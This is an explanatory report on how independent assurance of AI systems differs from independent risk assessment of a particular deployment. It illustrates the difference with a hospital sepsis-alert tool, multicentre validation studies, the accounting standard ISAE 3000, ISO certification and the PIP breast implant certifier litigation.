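# Independent assurance and independent risk assessment of deployed AI systems: what each verifies and who should perform them

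## Two questions about an AI system in use

An outside body can provide independent assurance or an independent risk assessment of an AI system that an organisation already uses. In assurance, it checks whether the evidence required by a rule or standard exists and is sound. In risk assessment, it works out how much harm the system could do in one particular use, how likely that harm is, and whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable. Both often go by the same names, especially "audit" and "assurance", so a buyer can easily mistake one for the other.

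A hypothetical hospital tool illustrates the difference between the two questions. The tool warns of sepsis, the body's extreme reaction to an infection and a leading cause of death in hospitals. It reads each patient's pulse, temperature and blood results from the electronic record, calculates a score several times an hour, and sends an alert when the score passes a threshold. Its maker has prepared a technical file covering the model, the data behind it, the test results, the known limits and the instructions for use. Two hospitals buy the tool and receive the same file.

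At Ashdown, a general hospital, most sepsis patients are already infected when they arrive through the emergency department. The laboratory returns results quickly, and a nurse with no other duties answers the alerts. Birchwood treats transplant and cancer patients, who tend to develop sepsis on the ward after weeks in bed. Its laboratory is slower at night, and the alerts go to a nurse who already has too many patients.

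There is only one file, so the question "Is the required evidence there, and is it sound?" has the same answer for both hospitals. Even if that answer is yes, the answer to "Is the tool safe enough on this ward?" can be yes at Ashdown and no at Birchwood, where the alerts may come late, or be so frequent and so often wrong that the nurse stops looking at them. This can happen even though the file is honest, complete and properly checked, because it contains nothing about Birchwood's night shift.

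The example closely resembles a real case. Epic Systems, a US maker of hospital-record software, released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, according to the company. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it over 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Their main measure was the probability that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it (0.5 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect). The result was 0.82 at the University of Michigan and 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland. Epic's own tests had given 0.83 to 0.86, so the company's figures were a fair guide to the model's general level of performance.

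They were a much poorer guide to any one hospital. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan would have had to send alerts from a score of 14 out of 100, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta from a score of 37. With thresholds set this way, 13% of the visits flagged at Michigan involved sepsis, compared with 26% at Oregon Health & Science University. Of the four sites, MetroHealth was where the model best separated patients with sepsis from those without, but only 20% of flagged visits there involved sepsis because few of its patients had it. Each site had already tuned the model on its own past patients. The study shows that accuracy varies from place to place, but it did not measure the model's effect on deaths, so a claim that this variation causes harm still needs a separate argument.

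Whoever checks the file also needs to know the subject well enough to notice when accurate figures could mislead. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) scored the same Epic model in two ways on 31,951 hospital stays. The model reached 0.86 when they used the common method, which takes only each patient's highest score before sepsis set in, but 0.62 when they counted every score it produced. Wong and colleagues also saw a drop when they counted every score, but a smaller one, to between 0.72 and 0.83 over the whole stay. A file that reported only the 0.86 could be complete and accurate and still lead a buyer to overestimate how well the alerts work.

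### The parties and the risk

The provider is the organisation that develops an AI product or puts it on the market, here the tool's maker. The deployer is the organisation that uses the product in its own work, here each hospital. Both terms come from the EU's AI Act, as reproduced by Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation. A hospital is both if it has a tool built for it and puts the tool into service under its own name.

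The intended use is the purpose, users and setting that the provider names for the product. If the provider's file describes this as "adult inpatients in acute hospitals, with alerts to trained nurses", Ashdown and Birchwood both fall within it. Staying within the intended use therefore does not prove that a particular use is safe.

The AI Act, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), written mainly for public bodies, defines a risk as a possible future event that affects an organisation's objectives, including financial losses as well as injuries to people. Teams score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. Unless the team adds a weighting, a very unlikely catastrophe (1 × 5) gets the same score as an almost certain but trivial event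 (5 × 1). The score doesn't show whether a risk is acceptable, so somebody with authority has to decide how much risk to tolerate. The UK government says a department's board should ideally approve that decision.

ISO/IEC's international standard *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines the standard terms for who performs a check. In a first-party check, an organisation examines itself or its own product. The check is still first-party if the organisation hires a consultant but controls the consultant's work. A second party has a user's interest in what is being examined, as a purchaser does. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest. An organisation's role therefore depends on what it is examining. Birchwood is a second party when it tests the maker's tool, but a first party when it examines how its own ward uses the tool.

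ISO/IEC also list regulators among the second parties, as representatives of users. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) defines a third party more broadly, as anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Taken literally, that would include a colleague from another department. In this report, a third party is an assessor that belongs to neither the provider nor the deployer.

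### From the tested model to the ward

Before release, a model is software that its developers run on stored records. Birchwood combines that software with a threshold, a laboratory, a rota of nurses and a set of habits, any of which can change the harm the system causes.

Epic advises against using its sepsis model's scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count has come back yet. A technical file should state this limit, but how much it matters depends on the hospital. Wong and colleagues found that the limit covered 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan. The model's performance also varied with the patients. It did better where more of the sepsis began in the emergency department, and worse at the specialist centres, whose patients were sicker and stayed longer.

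Staffing and safeguards also matter. To catch sepsis within the next twelve hours, a hospital in the study would have had to handle or silence about 21 to 35 alerts for each true case. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces this number, but the remaining alerts are no more accurate. If a nurse is available, a quick bedside check can separate the true alerts from the false ones. Only the hospital can carry out such a safeguard, although the maker can recommend it.

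An AI system can also change after it is deployed. The UK government warns that there is no "final version" to validate against, because new data, model updates and shifts in how people use the system can all bring new risks. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that an audit's conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, and that findings should lapse automatically once a key assumption fails. They are writing about the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, which change faster than most hospital software, so that timescale may not apply to a sepsis tool. Their other point applies better. They argue that even a thorough audit of the developer needs to be supplemented by assessments of particular high-risk deployments, and that an audit of a company further down the supply chain is fully credible only if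 someone has audited the underlying model.

NIST, the US standards institute, considers monitoring after deployment crucial because AI systems vary in ways that are hard to predict.

### What people mean by "assurance"

In practice, people often use the terms auditing, impact assessment, evaluation and assurance interchangeably, as Bogen (2025) complains in *Assessing AI*. The trouble with "assurance" comes more from conflicting definitions, each of them careful, than from careless use.

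The broadest definition comes from the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), where assurance means measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is. Its sample of techniques includes compliance audits, bias audits and risk assessment, so by this definition anyone who assesses the risk at Birchwood is doing assurance. An earlier UK government roadmap also treated assessing open-ended risks as part of assurance, along with assessing performance and compliance. The assessor can be an insider, since the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts developers and deployers among those who can do the work. Yet the 2024 guidance also includes the statement that "without standards we have advice, not assurance", and an open-ended search for risks does not seem to meet that condition.

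Accountants, from whom the term came, define assurance more narrowly. Under their international standard, available as the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2015), a practitioner gathers enough suitable evidence to state a conclusion about information that comes from measuring something against criteria. The conclusion is meant to give more confidence to people other than the party responsible for what was measured. For the sepsis tool, the practitioner might sign a report on whether the maker's accuracy figures follow the rules of a named test. This definition excludes management consulting but includes audits of company accounts, which are the best-known kind of assurance and have their own standards.

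Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University also appeal to accounting but define assurance differently. They say an audit focuses on a system's outcomes, mostly happens after deployment and looks for what is wrong. Assurance covers the process as well as the outcomes, continues throughout the system's life and helps people improve it, with audit as one major element. The accounting standard gives this definition little support, because an assessor who works continuously with the developers to reduce risk looks rather like the consultant whom accountants exclude from assurance. But Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the word "assurance" partly for its connotations, because "audit" suggests punishment and they wanted something more constructive.

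*Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), classifies assessments by who performs them. It separates self-assessments, "including impact or risk assessments", from independent evaluations, which include audits. An independent risk assessment has no obvious place in that scheme, but some of the questions NTIA wants auditors to ask would require one. Auditors could largely use the maker's records to answer whether a system's controls and performance are as claimed. NTIA also wants them to ask whether the system suits its actual deployment and has reduced risks enough, and nobody can answer those questions for Birchwood without knowing Birchwood. One commenter told NTIA that audits should stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions if auditors could be liable for false assurance. That advice is sensible for checking claims,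 but much harder to follow when judging how much danger a ward should accept.

Bogen's own scheme avoids the problem by placing each exercise on two scales, one for how open its question is and one for how independent its assessors are. The two can vary more or less separately. Outsiders can search broadly for unforeseen harms, and a developer can run a narrow test on its own product.

From here on, "assurance" has a narrow meaning, close to the one accountants use. It is an independent check of stated evidence or claims against criteria, which are requirements fixed in advance, and it ends in a stated conclusion. Some writers use "audit" to cover one of the two questions and others use it to cover both, so the word appears here only where a law, a profession or a particular author uses it.

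The narrow sense of assurance excludes much of the UK's AI assurance market, since third-party firms are a relatively small portion of it, according to the UK government. It also excludes the steady, constructive help that the Carnegie Mellon researchers have in mind. Most seriously, a system can pass assurance in this sense and still pose a danger that nobody thought to write a criterion for.

The border between assurance and risk assessment is also less sharp than the definition suggests, because ISO/IEC allow requirements to be detailed or general. An outsider can check the criterion "The file must include a test on at least 1,000 adult inpatients" from the file. "The system must be acceptably safe in use" is formally also a criterion, but checking it requires a risk assessment. The distinction is useful where criteria are specific enough that two competent people with the same evidence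 would mostly agree on whether they are met.

### Four combinations

When the criteria are that specific, either question can have a favorable answer while the other does not. In the lower row of the table, the maker's file has a new fault.

| | Use acceptable | Use not acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence in order** | Ashdown: the file is complete and sound, and a nurse is free to answer each alert. | Birchwood: the file is the same, but false alarms swamp the night nurse and real ones go unanswered. |
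| **Evidence not in order** | Ashdown: the file lacks a required test report, but the hospital's own trial went well and staff still make their routine sepsis checks. | Birchwood: the maker tested the tool on the wrong kind of patient, and the ward has dropped its routine checks because it trusts the alerts. |

People tend to resist the lower left cell. Ashdown's patients are no less safe without the report if the hospital has good evidence of its own, such as a trial of some months in which the tool scored patients silently and staff compared the scores with what happened. The law may still keep the tool off the wards until the maker supplies the report. A third hospital with no such trial would have good reason to ask for the report.

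## What independent assurance verifies

Suppose the maker of the sepsis tool hires an outside firm to check the accuracy figures in its file so that hospitals will trust them. An accounting firm will probably follow ISAE 3000, the profession's international standard for assurance on anything other than past financial statements.

### From accepting the job to signing the report

An assurance engagement has at least three parties. The responsible party, here the tool's maker, answers for what is being examined. The practitioner does the checking and signs the report. The intended users, such as the two hospitals, will rely on the report. The maker, the users, a legislature or another party may commission the work, and who commissions it can affect the practitioner's independence.

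The practitioner has to distinguish the tool's performance from the maker's statement about it. Under ISAE 3000, the performance is the "underlying subject matter". A statement such as "0.84 on 12,000 adult hospital stays" is the "subject matter information", which results from measuring the tool against criteria. In an attestation engagement, the maker or its consultant does the measuring, and the practitioner concludes whether the statement is free of material misstatement, possibly without running the tool on any patient records. In a direct engagement, the practitioner also does the measuring.

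A misstatement is material if it could reasonably influence the users' decisions, and an omission can be a misstatement. A maker that reported only the higher of Tuttle and colleagues' two scores for the Epic model, without explaining the method behind it, might be making a material omission.

Before accepting the job, the practitioner has to decide whether the criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Complete criteria leave out nothing that could reasonably be expected to affect the users' decisions. Reliable criteria give reasonably consistent results when different practitioners apply them in similar circumstances. Vague descriptions of expectations don't qualify, so "the tool is safe" would fail as a criterion. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (Brown, 2026) makes the same point about "the system is fair". Nobody can audit that claim, in Brown's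 view, but a practitioner could audit the claim that a hiring system selects different groups at rates within a stated tolerance.

If suitable criteria exist for only part of the subject, the practitioner can accept an engagement on that part alone. The "independent assurance report" a hospital receives on the sepsis tool may therefore cover only one test in the file. A careful reader can find this out because the report has to identify the criteria.

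When a law or a recognised expert body has set the criteria through an open process, the practitioner may presume that they are suitable unless something indicates otherwise. This saves much argument, but it also means that practitioners scrutinise the most authoritative criteria least. AI has few such criteria so far. Brown reports that people usually develop criteria for the particular engagement, which leaves the practitioner with more work to judge whether they are suitable.

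The practitioner then needs evidence that is sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality. More evidence may not make up for poor quality. Evidence is generally more reliable if it comes from outside the organisation under examination, if the practitioner obtained it directly, and if it is written. For the sepsis tool, a practitioner could recalculate the 0.84 from the stored scores, repeat part of the test, and ask the hospital that supplied the patient records to confirm that it did. The practitioner must also ask the maker to state in writing that it has handed over everything relevant it knows of.

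ISAE 3000 allows the practitioner to accept documents as genuine until there is reason to believe otherwise, unless the job is to establish whether they are genuine. This allowance becomes important when somebody is lying, although the practitioner must still be sceptical and consider how reliable each piece of information is.

Few accountants can judge a sepsis model unaided. The partner in charge can bring in an expert, but the practitioner remains responsible for the conclusion, so the partner must know enough about the subject to accept that responsibility. The IAASB (2026), which writes the standard, has amended it as part of a project on the use of external experts, and the changes apply to engagements that begin on or after December 15, 2026. Brown thinks the shortage of skills is more serious than a lack of technical knowledge among accountants, because firms trained in assurance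 often can't test AI systems and the firms best able to test them often have little assurance training.

The engagement ends in a written conclusion. If the practitioner finds a material error, the conclusion is either qualified ("except for" the error) or, when the error is serious and widespread enough, adverse. If the practitioner couldn't get the necessary evidence, they can qualify the conclusion, decline to give one, or withdraw. A conclusion about a process ordinarily covers only the period examined, and the practitioner has no duty to check further after the date of the report. That date may be especially important for software that its maker updates every few months.

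### How sure the practitioner is

Practitioners offer two levels of assurance, reasonable and limited. For reasonable assurance, they reduce the risk of approving a materially misstated claim to an acceptably low level. For limited assurance, they accept a higher risk, but the work must still increase users' confidence by an amount that is "clearly more than inconsequential".

For reasonable assurance on the sepsis figures, the practitioner would have to examine the maker's internal controls over how it produced them, not just ask staff whether the controls exist. To rely on a control, such as a second engineer's check of the test data, the practitioner would also have to test whether it worked. For limited assurance, the practitioner could examine fewer items and rely more on interviews and on whether the figures look plausible.

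The wording of the conclusion shows the level of assurance. A reasonable assurance conclusion is positive: "In our opinion," the figures follow the rules of the named test in all material respects. A limited assurance conclusion says roughly that nothing has come to the practitioner's attention to suggest otherwise. Because a hurried buyer could easily read the two as equivalent, a limited assurance report must state that its assurance is "substantially lower" than reasonable assurance and summarize the work done. The summary matters because limited assurance ranges from barely meaningful to just short of reasonable, so two limited assurance reports can rest on very different amounts of work.

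Reasonable assurance isn't certainty either, since practitioners test selectively and most evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. The criteria and the size of error that counts as material are the same at both levels. Paying for the higher level therefore gives Birchwood a better reason to believe the 0.84 but doesn't make that figure more relevant to transplant patients.

### A certificate for the organisation

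The maker might offer a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, instead of an assurance report. An AI management system is the connected set of policies, objectives and processes by which an organisation governs the AI it provides, develops or uses. It covers risk, data quality, data protection, security, ethics and how the organisation checks its algorithms. The maker could be certified for how it develops software, and Birchwood for how it manages the software it buys.

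Either certificate is evidence about an organisation. Brown points out that an organisation with excellent governance documents can still deploy a hiring model with biased results, and that an audit of its management system won't detect the bias. Brown works for BABL AI, a firm that audits algorithms, and so has a commercial interest in persuading people they need more than a certificate. Still, the standards bodies make much the same distinction. ISO/IEC (2025) treat AI product certification as a separate scheme, in which an assessor can reuse a 42001 certificate to avoid repeating tests.

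That 2025 document is ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the certifiers. Certifiers of management systems already have a general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, and 42006 adds requirements specific to AI. It covers conflicts of interest, liability, the technical competence of staff and how they must demonstrate it, and the use of outside experts. A binding annex covers how long an audit should take. Other clauses cover sampling when a client has several sites, remote audits, surveillance after certification, and the suspension or withdrawal of a certificate. Accreditation bodies can use the document to assess certifiers. According to BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), specific competence criteria are needed because this kind of certification is a new market.

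A minimum audit time is a modest but useful protection, because a certifier who competes on price has a reason to hurry. But even a properly staffed and unhurried audit under 42006 can establish at most that the maker has a sound system for managing its AI. A hospital can sensibly count that in the maker's favor, just as it might prefer a supplier with a good safety department.

### Four depths of checking

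Two practitioners who both "check the file" may do very different work. For example, a rule might require the sepsis tool's file to include a report of a test on at least 1,000 adult inpatients. The report must state who the patients were, the alert threshold, and the number of missed cases and false alerts. A practitioner can check four things about that report, each harder to establish than the last.

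| Check | What the practitioner does | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The document exists** | Finds a dated and signed test report in the file. | The report leaves out the missed cases. |
| **It is complete** | Compares the report with the list of items in the rule. | The maker invented the figures or tested an older version. |
| **It is true** | Recalculates the figures from the stored scores, checks the version number, and confirms the source of the records with the hospital that supplied them. | The test was honest, but a tool with these results is not good enough for the ward that will use it. |
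| **It is adequate** | Judges whether the results are good enough for the purpose. | The judgement is mistaken, or the ward has changed since. |

A clerk with a copy of the rule could do the first two checks in an afternoon. Checking for truth requires access to the underlying data and someone who can work with it. Adequacy is harder to classify because the word covers two kinds of judgement.

If the rule sets a number, for instance that the tool must catch at least 60% of sepsis cases in the test, ordinary assurance can check whether the tool meets it. Whether 60% is good enough for Birchwood depends on how ill its patients are, what the nurses do when the tool gives no alert, and how many deaths the hospital would accept in exchange for fewer false alarms. Ordinary assurance does not cover that question, and no document from the maker can settle it.

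The boundary between assurance and risk assessment is not always clear. An assurance practitioner has to ask whether the criteria are complete, and a good one would object to a test that ignored false alerts, thinking of the harm they could cause on the ward. But that objection would be about what hospitals need to be told, and would not settle whether any particular hospital should switch the tool on. The boundary is even harder to draw when the document in the file is itself a risk assessment, because judging whether a risk assessment is adequate requires a separate kind of review.

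### Fifty-nine clean records

Practitioners also check controls, which are steps meant to prevent a failure or catch it in time. Suppose Birchwood requires a nurse to see the patient within 30 minutes of every alert and to record the visit. A practitioner draws 59 alerts at random from the 10,000 the tool sent last year, looks up the records, and finds a recorded visit within 30 minutes for each one.

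If the nurses had really missed 5% of the alerts, each draw would have had a 95% chance of turning up a proper visit. The chance that all 59 draws would do so is

0.95^59 ≈ 0.048

or just under 5%. If the nurses had missed more than 5%, the chance would be smaller still. The practitioner can therefore state, with 95% confidence, that the control fails less than 5% of the time. Fifty-nine is the smallest sample that supports this statement, because 58 clean records would leave a chance of 0.051.

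The 95% describes how reliable the method is. It will wrongly pass fewer than one in twenty of the controls that fail 5% of the time or more. The 95% isn't the probability that this ward's control is working, or a measure of the whole engagement. Under ISAE 3000, the overall level of assurance is a matter of professional judgement that practitioners can't ordinarily express as a number.

"Less than 5%" may also be a weaker claim than it sounds, since 5% of 10,000 alerts is 500 patients or repeat alerts that no nurse attended to in time. The practitioner would need 299 clean records to lower the limit to 1%, or a planned sample of 93 to tolerate one failure and still claim "less than 5%".

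An average can also hide the failures that matter most. Suppose 4% of Birchwood's alerts come between two and five in the morning and nobody answers them. If every other alert is answered, the overall failure rate is 4%, so the statement "less than 5%" is true. A random sample of 59 alerts has about a 9% chance of including none of the unanswered ones. And if the practitioner accepts the records as genuine, all 59 will show no failures when a nurse fills in the visits at the end of the shift, whether or not they took place.

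Even if none of this goes wrong and the nurses arrive on time for all 10,000 alerts, the practitioner hasn't learned whether the control is enough. Thirty minutes may be too long for a patient with a severely weakened immune system. The nurse may have to wait another two hours for a doctor who can prescribe antibiotics. And at the threshold Wong and colleagues used to compare hospitals, which catches 60% of sepsis cases, the other 40% never trigger an alert, so answering every alert doesn't help those patients. A larger sample would only give a more precise estimate of how often the nurses follow the rule.

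Even the first step, choosing a sample size, is unsettled for an AI model's own outputs. Brown thinks the profession has no agreed answer on how many outputs are enough when a system's behaviour varies from run to run and from one setting to another. The arithmetic above works only for outputs drawn from the conditions the user cares about, so fifty-nine good outputs on Ashdown's patients don't support the same statement about Birchwood's.

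### The breast implants that passed

In 2010 the French authorities found that the French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had been making breast implants from industrial silicone that didn't meet quality standards. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries had received PIP implants, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit*. An independent German certifier, TÜV Rheinland, had been assessing PIP for much of the time it was using that silicone.

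PIP had appointed TÜV Rheinland to assess its quality system, the procedures meant to ensure that its products met EU requirements. EU law moved breast implants into its highest risk class in 2003, and under the procedure used in this case the certifier also had to examine a file on the product's design. According to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015), TÜV Rheinland has maintained that its job was only to inspect the manufacturing process, not to check the implants themselves.

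The CJEU, the EU's highest court, set out what the certifier did in *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), known as Schmitt, case C-219/15. Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. Elisabeth Schmitt, who received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012, sued the certifier for €40,000. She argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP wasn't using an approved silicone.

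In terms of the four checks, the documents existed, and nobody in the case argued that a page was missing, but they didn't describe what PIP was putting into the implants. A check for truth would have compared the paperwork with purchases or with an actual implant, and TÜV Rheinland did neither. An announced visit is a weak substitute because the manufacturer knows when to have everything in order.

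The German courts had asked whether EU law obliged the certifier to do more. The CJEU held that the certifier had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or look at business records, though it had the power to do all three. It had to act with due diligence and stay alert, and if there was evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court also held that the certifier's involvement was meant to protect patients, which a German appeal court had denied, but it left national law to decide when a patient could claim damages.

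That ruling is a reasonable reading of the directive, but the duty to investigate further depends on evidence of a problem, and a certifier is less likely to find any if it never checks the manufacturer's purchase ledger. The rule works well when a manufacturer makes honest mistakes in plain sight, but it may never take effect when a manufacturer hides what it is doing.

French courts disagreed about the case for more than a decade. A court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013. In 2015 the appeal court at Aix-en-Provence reversed the decision, ruling that the certifier had no obligation to take samples or test implants already on the market. France's highest court then overturned the reversal, as AP's *French Court Overturns Breast Implant Ruling* reports, and the case had to be tried again.

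In February 2021 the court at Aix ruled against TÜV Rheinland in proceedings that involved more than 13,000 women. According to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021), the judges thought the company should have noticed an "obvious discrepancy" between the amount of gel PIP bought from its only authorised supplier and the number of breast implants it made. An auditor would call that comparison an analytical procedure. It is ordinary, inexpensive audit work that requires little more than two totals and a rough idea of how much gel an implant contains, although the judges had the advantage of knowing which totals to compare.

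AP's *PIP breast implant victims should receive compensation, rules Paris court* (2021) reports that a Paris appeal court also found the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, negligent in May 2021. TÜV Rheinland says it won on many of the claims in that ruling, including all those over implants fitted before September 2006, and its *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) describes the 2021 appeal judgments as very different from one another. Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) reports that the court at Aix awarded €3,000 each in 2021 and, in a later ruling, an average of €16,555 to a group of 13 women.

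In two 2024 decisions, France's highest court accepted that the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, could be liable. According to the summary in *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025), it should have carried out inspections that were unannounced or that responded to the facts before it, which could have revealed the defect. The decisions can be reconciled with Schmitt, because the EU court had ruled out a general duty to make surprise visits but not a duty arising from warning signs in a particular case, and had left liability to national law.

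EU law has since made some of the optional checks compulsory. The Medical Device Regulation, as adopted in 2017, requires certifiers of higher-risk devices to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and to test samples of the product. For a physical implant, this extends the required check from the paperwork to the device itself. A certifier of the sepsis tool could do something similar by running the installed version on records the maker had never seen.

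Unlike PIP, most makers of hospital software don't commit fraud, but even an honest maker's file can stop matching its product, for example after an update that nobody retested. A practitioner who only reads the file will miss the mismatch, as TÜV Rheinland missed the silicone.

### A trial on two AI systems

There is little direct evidence about how well third-party assurance works on AI. Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University designed an assurance procedure and tried it on a tool that labelled business documents at a large private firm and on another meant to help a public agency allocate housing assistance. Neither was in live use at the time, because the firm had already withdrawn the document tool and the agency was still testing the housing tool.

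Under the procedure, the assessor first identifies who leads, designs, develops, deploys, uses and is affected by the system. The assessor then interviews these people about each stage of the system's life, from the original idea to monitoring, and collects the data, code, models and documents. The assessor grades each aspect from "Lagging" to "Industry-Leading", with separate grades for the team's process and the outcome. The final report gives the whole system one of four ratings. The lowest is for systems the assessor did not get enough access to evaluate.

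In the trial, Kim and colleagues interviewed four people about the document tool and seven about the housing tool, for one to two hours each. They heard that the firm had built the document tool largely because its leaders wanted to be seen doing something with AI, despite scant evidence that it was feasible. In one project, the developers had not properly consulted the intended users early on and, one designer said, ended up "building something that no one was asking for". A future user of the housing tool wanted to know how it would affect people downstream but had no way to find out. Both projects had lost knowledge as staff left.

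These findings are useful, and a check for missing documents would probably not have produced them. But they came entirely from conversations. The researchers collected no data, models, performance records or documentation for either system, though their own procedure calls for them. They could examine what people remembered about the process, but they left the half of the procedure that grades results largely untested. A real engagement with so little material might well deserve the lowest of their four ratings, for inadequate access.

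The researchers also used the first system to develop the grading scheme, so only the second came close to being a fresh test of it. They didn't report whether two assessors working separately would give the same grades, which matters because the grades depend on phrases such as "some" or "most" of existing best practices. An accountant would ask whether criteria worded like that are reliable in the sense of ISAE 3000. Nobody checked whether the recommendations improved either system, or compared the procedure with a cheaper one.

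Six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance gave their views on the procedure after a ten-minute presentation. Most thought it was comprehensive and easy to learn, though some expected assessors to differ in their judgements, and one called it too high-level. Another could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance. The researchers found the experts through their own contacts and by referral, and part of the funding came from PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance. The researchers describe the evidence as exploratory, which seems right. It shows that outsiders can learn worthwhile things by asking structured questions, but not whether their ratings are consistent or make systems safer.

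### Prescribed evidence and box-ticking

There is a good case for rules that prescribe the evidence in detail, because practitioners can then give the most consistent conclusions. A second practitioner with the same file and list of required evidence should reach the same result or be able to show where the first went wrong. ISAE 3000 warns that without suitable criteria, any conclusion is open to individual interpretation.

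A rule requiring a single method would also let buyers compare tools. If one sepsis tool gets 0.86 when its maker counts each patient's highest score, and a rival gets 0.70 when its maker counts every score, Ashdown can't tell which is better. One expert in the Carnegie Mellon trial valued the procedure for a similar reason, because it promotes "a mutual understanding of what good looks like".

Prescribed evidence also makes a rule easier to enforce, because it is much simpler to show that a required test report is missing than to prove that an assessor showed poor judgement. In the PIP litigation, courts spent years arguing over when the certifier should have used its discretionary legal powers to make surprise visits and carry out tests. If the law had required one unannounced visit every few years, a judge could have checked whether it took place.

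Critics call such rules box-ticking, and there is evidence for this. PIP's quality system passed a decade of visits. Kim and colleagues worry that organisations may use assurance, including their own procedure, for "performative compliance", or complying for the sake of appearances. People who write rules also tend to require what assessors already know how to check. Brown reports that most of the audit requirements under the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, were procedural. The big accounting firms could handle those, but the field was not ready to assess how the algorithms behaved, because there were hardly any criteria for doing so.

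Some of this criticism applies only to shallow rules. A legislator can require a check that a document is true as easily as a check that it exists, as the EU did when it required sample tests of medical devices. Deeper checks cost more, and clients can learn to prepare for them. ISAE 3000, the accountants' assurance standard, cautions that discussing the details of planned checks with the client can make them too predictable. A surprise visit or a fresh set of patient records helps make the checks harder to predict.

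The rest of the criticism is harder to answer because it concerns what any fixed list can contain. Whoever writes the list has to decide in advance what matters for every hospital. They could require the maker to report false alerts, or even to test the tool on transplant patients, but they couldn't require anything about the nurse who covers Birchwood's night shift because they don't know about her. If they added enough local questions to cover each ward, every hospital would have a different list, and Ashdown could no longer use the results to compare tools.

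## What an assessment of a particular use has to establish

A risk assessment of the tool's use at Birchwood has to start at Birchwood, because an assessor can't learn about its night nurse anywhere else. ISO 31000, the general international standard for risk management, divides assessment into identifying risks, analysing them and evaluating them against criteria. The toolkit that the UK government published in September 2026 is a current official procedure for doing this with AI. The government wrote it for teams that buy, build or run AI systems, but an outside assessor could follow the same steps.

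### Defining the system and its use

The assessor first records exactly which system is in use. "Epic's sepsis model", for example, can mean the first version, the second version as supplied, or the second version retrained on a hospital's own past patients. According to Wong and colleagues, 95 US health care organisations were using the second version in August 2025, while more than 100 still used the first, which is much less accurate.

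The model's performance also depends on where it is used. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version silently over 198,494 visits at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system. On the ranking measure described earlier, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care for predicting sepsis within the next eight hours. Performance can also vary with patients' age. In the Boston-area hospitals that Tuttle and colleagues studied, the model caught 67% of sepsis cases in patients over 69 but only 35% in those under 34, although the younger group had just 54 cases.

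A useful description of how Birchwood uses the tool would therefore name the version, the wards, the kinds of patient, the alert threshold, who receives the alert and what that person is supposed to do next. It should also record how staff handled sepsis before they had the tool. This is easy to leave out, but without it nobody can tell whether the tool has made the wards safer.

### Finding the hazards and scoring them

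A hazard is something that could lead to harm. At Birchwood, the tool could miss a patient, or send an alert when nobody is free to respond. A false alarm could lead a doctor to prescribe antibiotics the patient doesn't need. The link to the laboratory could fail at night and leave scores falsely low. Nurses could come to assume that a patient is fine when the tool sends no alert, and skip their routine checks.

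The UK government sorts risks into nine categories, including finance, fairness, security and harm to people, and tells teams to collect as many scenarios as they can, however unlikely. Some of its prompts suit a hospital ward well. For example, if the system depends on a human user to work properly, the team has to ask whether that user has the necessary expertise and information.

The scoring is weaker because the likelihood scale doesn't specify a period or a number of patients. A score of 1 covers anything below 5%, and a score of 5 anything above 80%. Suppose a fault in the tool kills one patient in 1,000. For any one patient, the likelihood of death from the fault is far below 5%, which scores 1. For a hospital with 10,000 patients a year, at least one death a year is practically certain, which scores 5. Multiplying by the top impact score of 5 gives the same fault a risk score of either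 5 or 25, so the assessor has to choose the period and number of patients before scoring anything.

The government's table of impact levels is a poor fit for a hospital. It measures impact by things like financial loss, downtime, staff turnover, complaints and press coverage, and has no line for injury or death. A delay of four to eight hours in access to a service counts as "moderate". Dutta and colleagues cite research that associates each hour's delay in treating sepsis with a 4% increase in mortality, which would make a six-hour delay very serious. The government tells teams to consult experts and the people concerned when they can't quantify an impact. A hospital would need to do that and write its own severity scale.

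### The same tool in two hospitals

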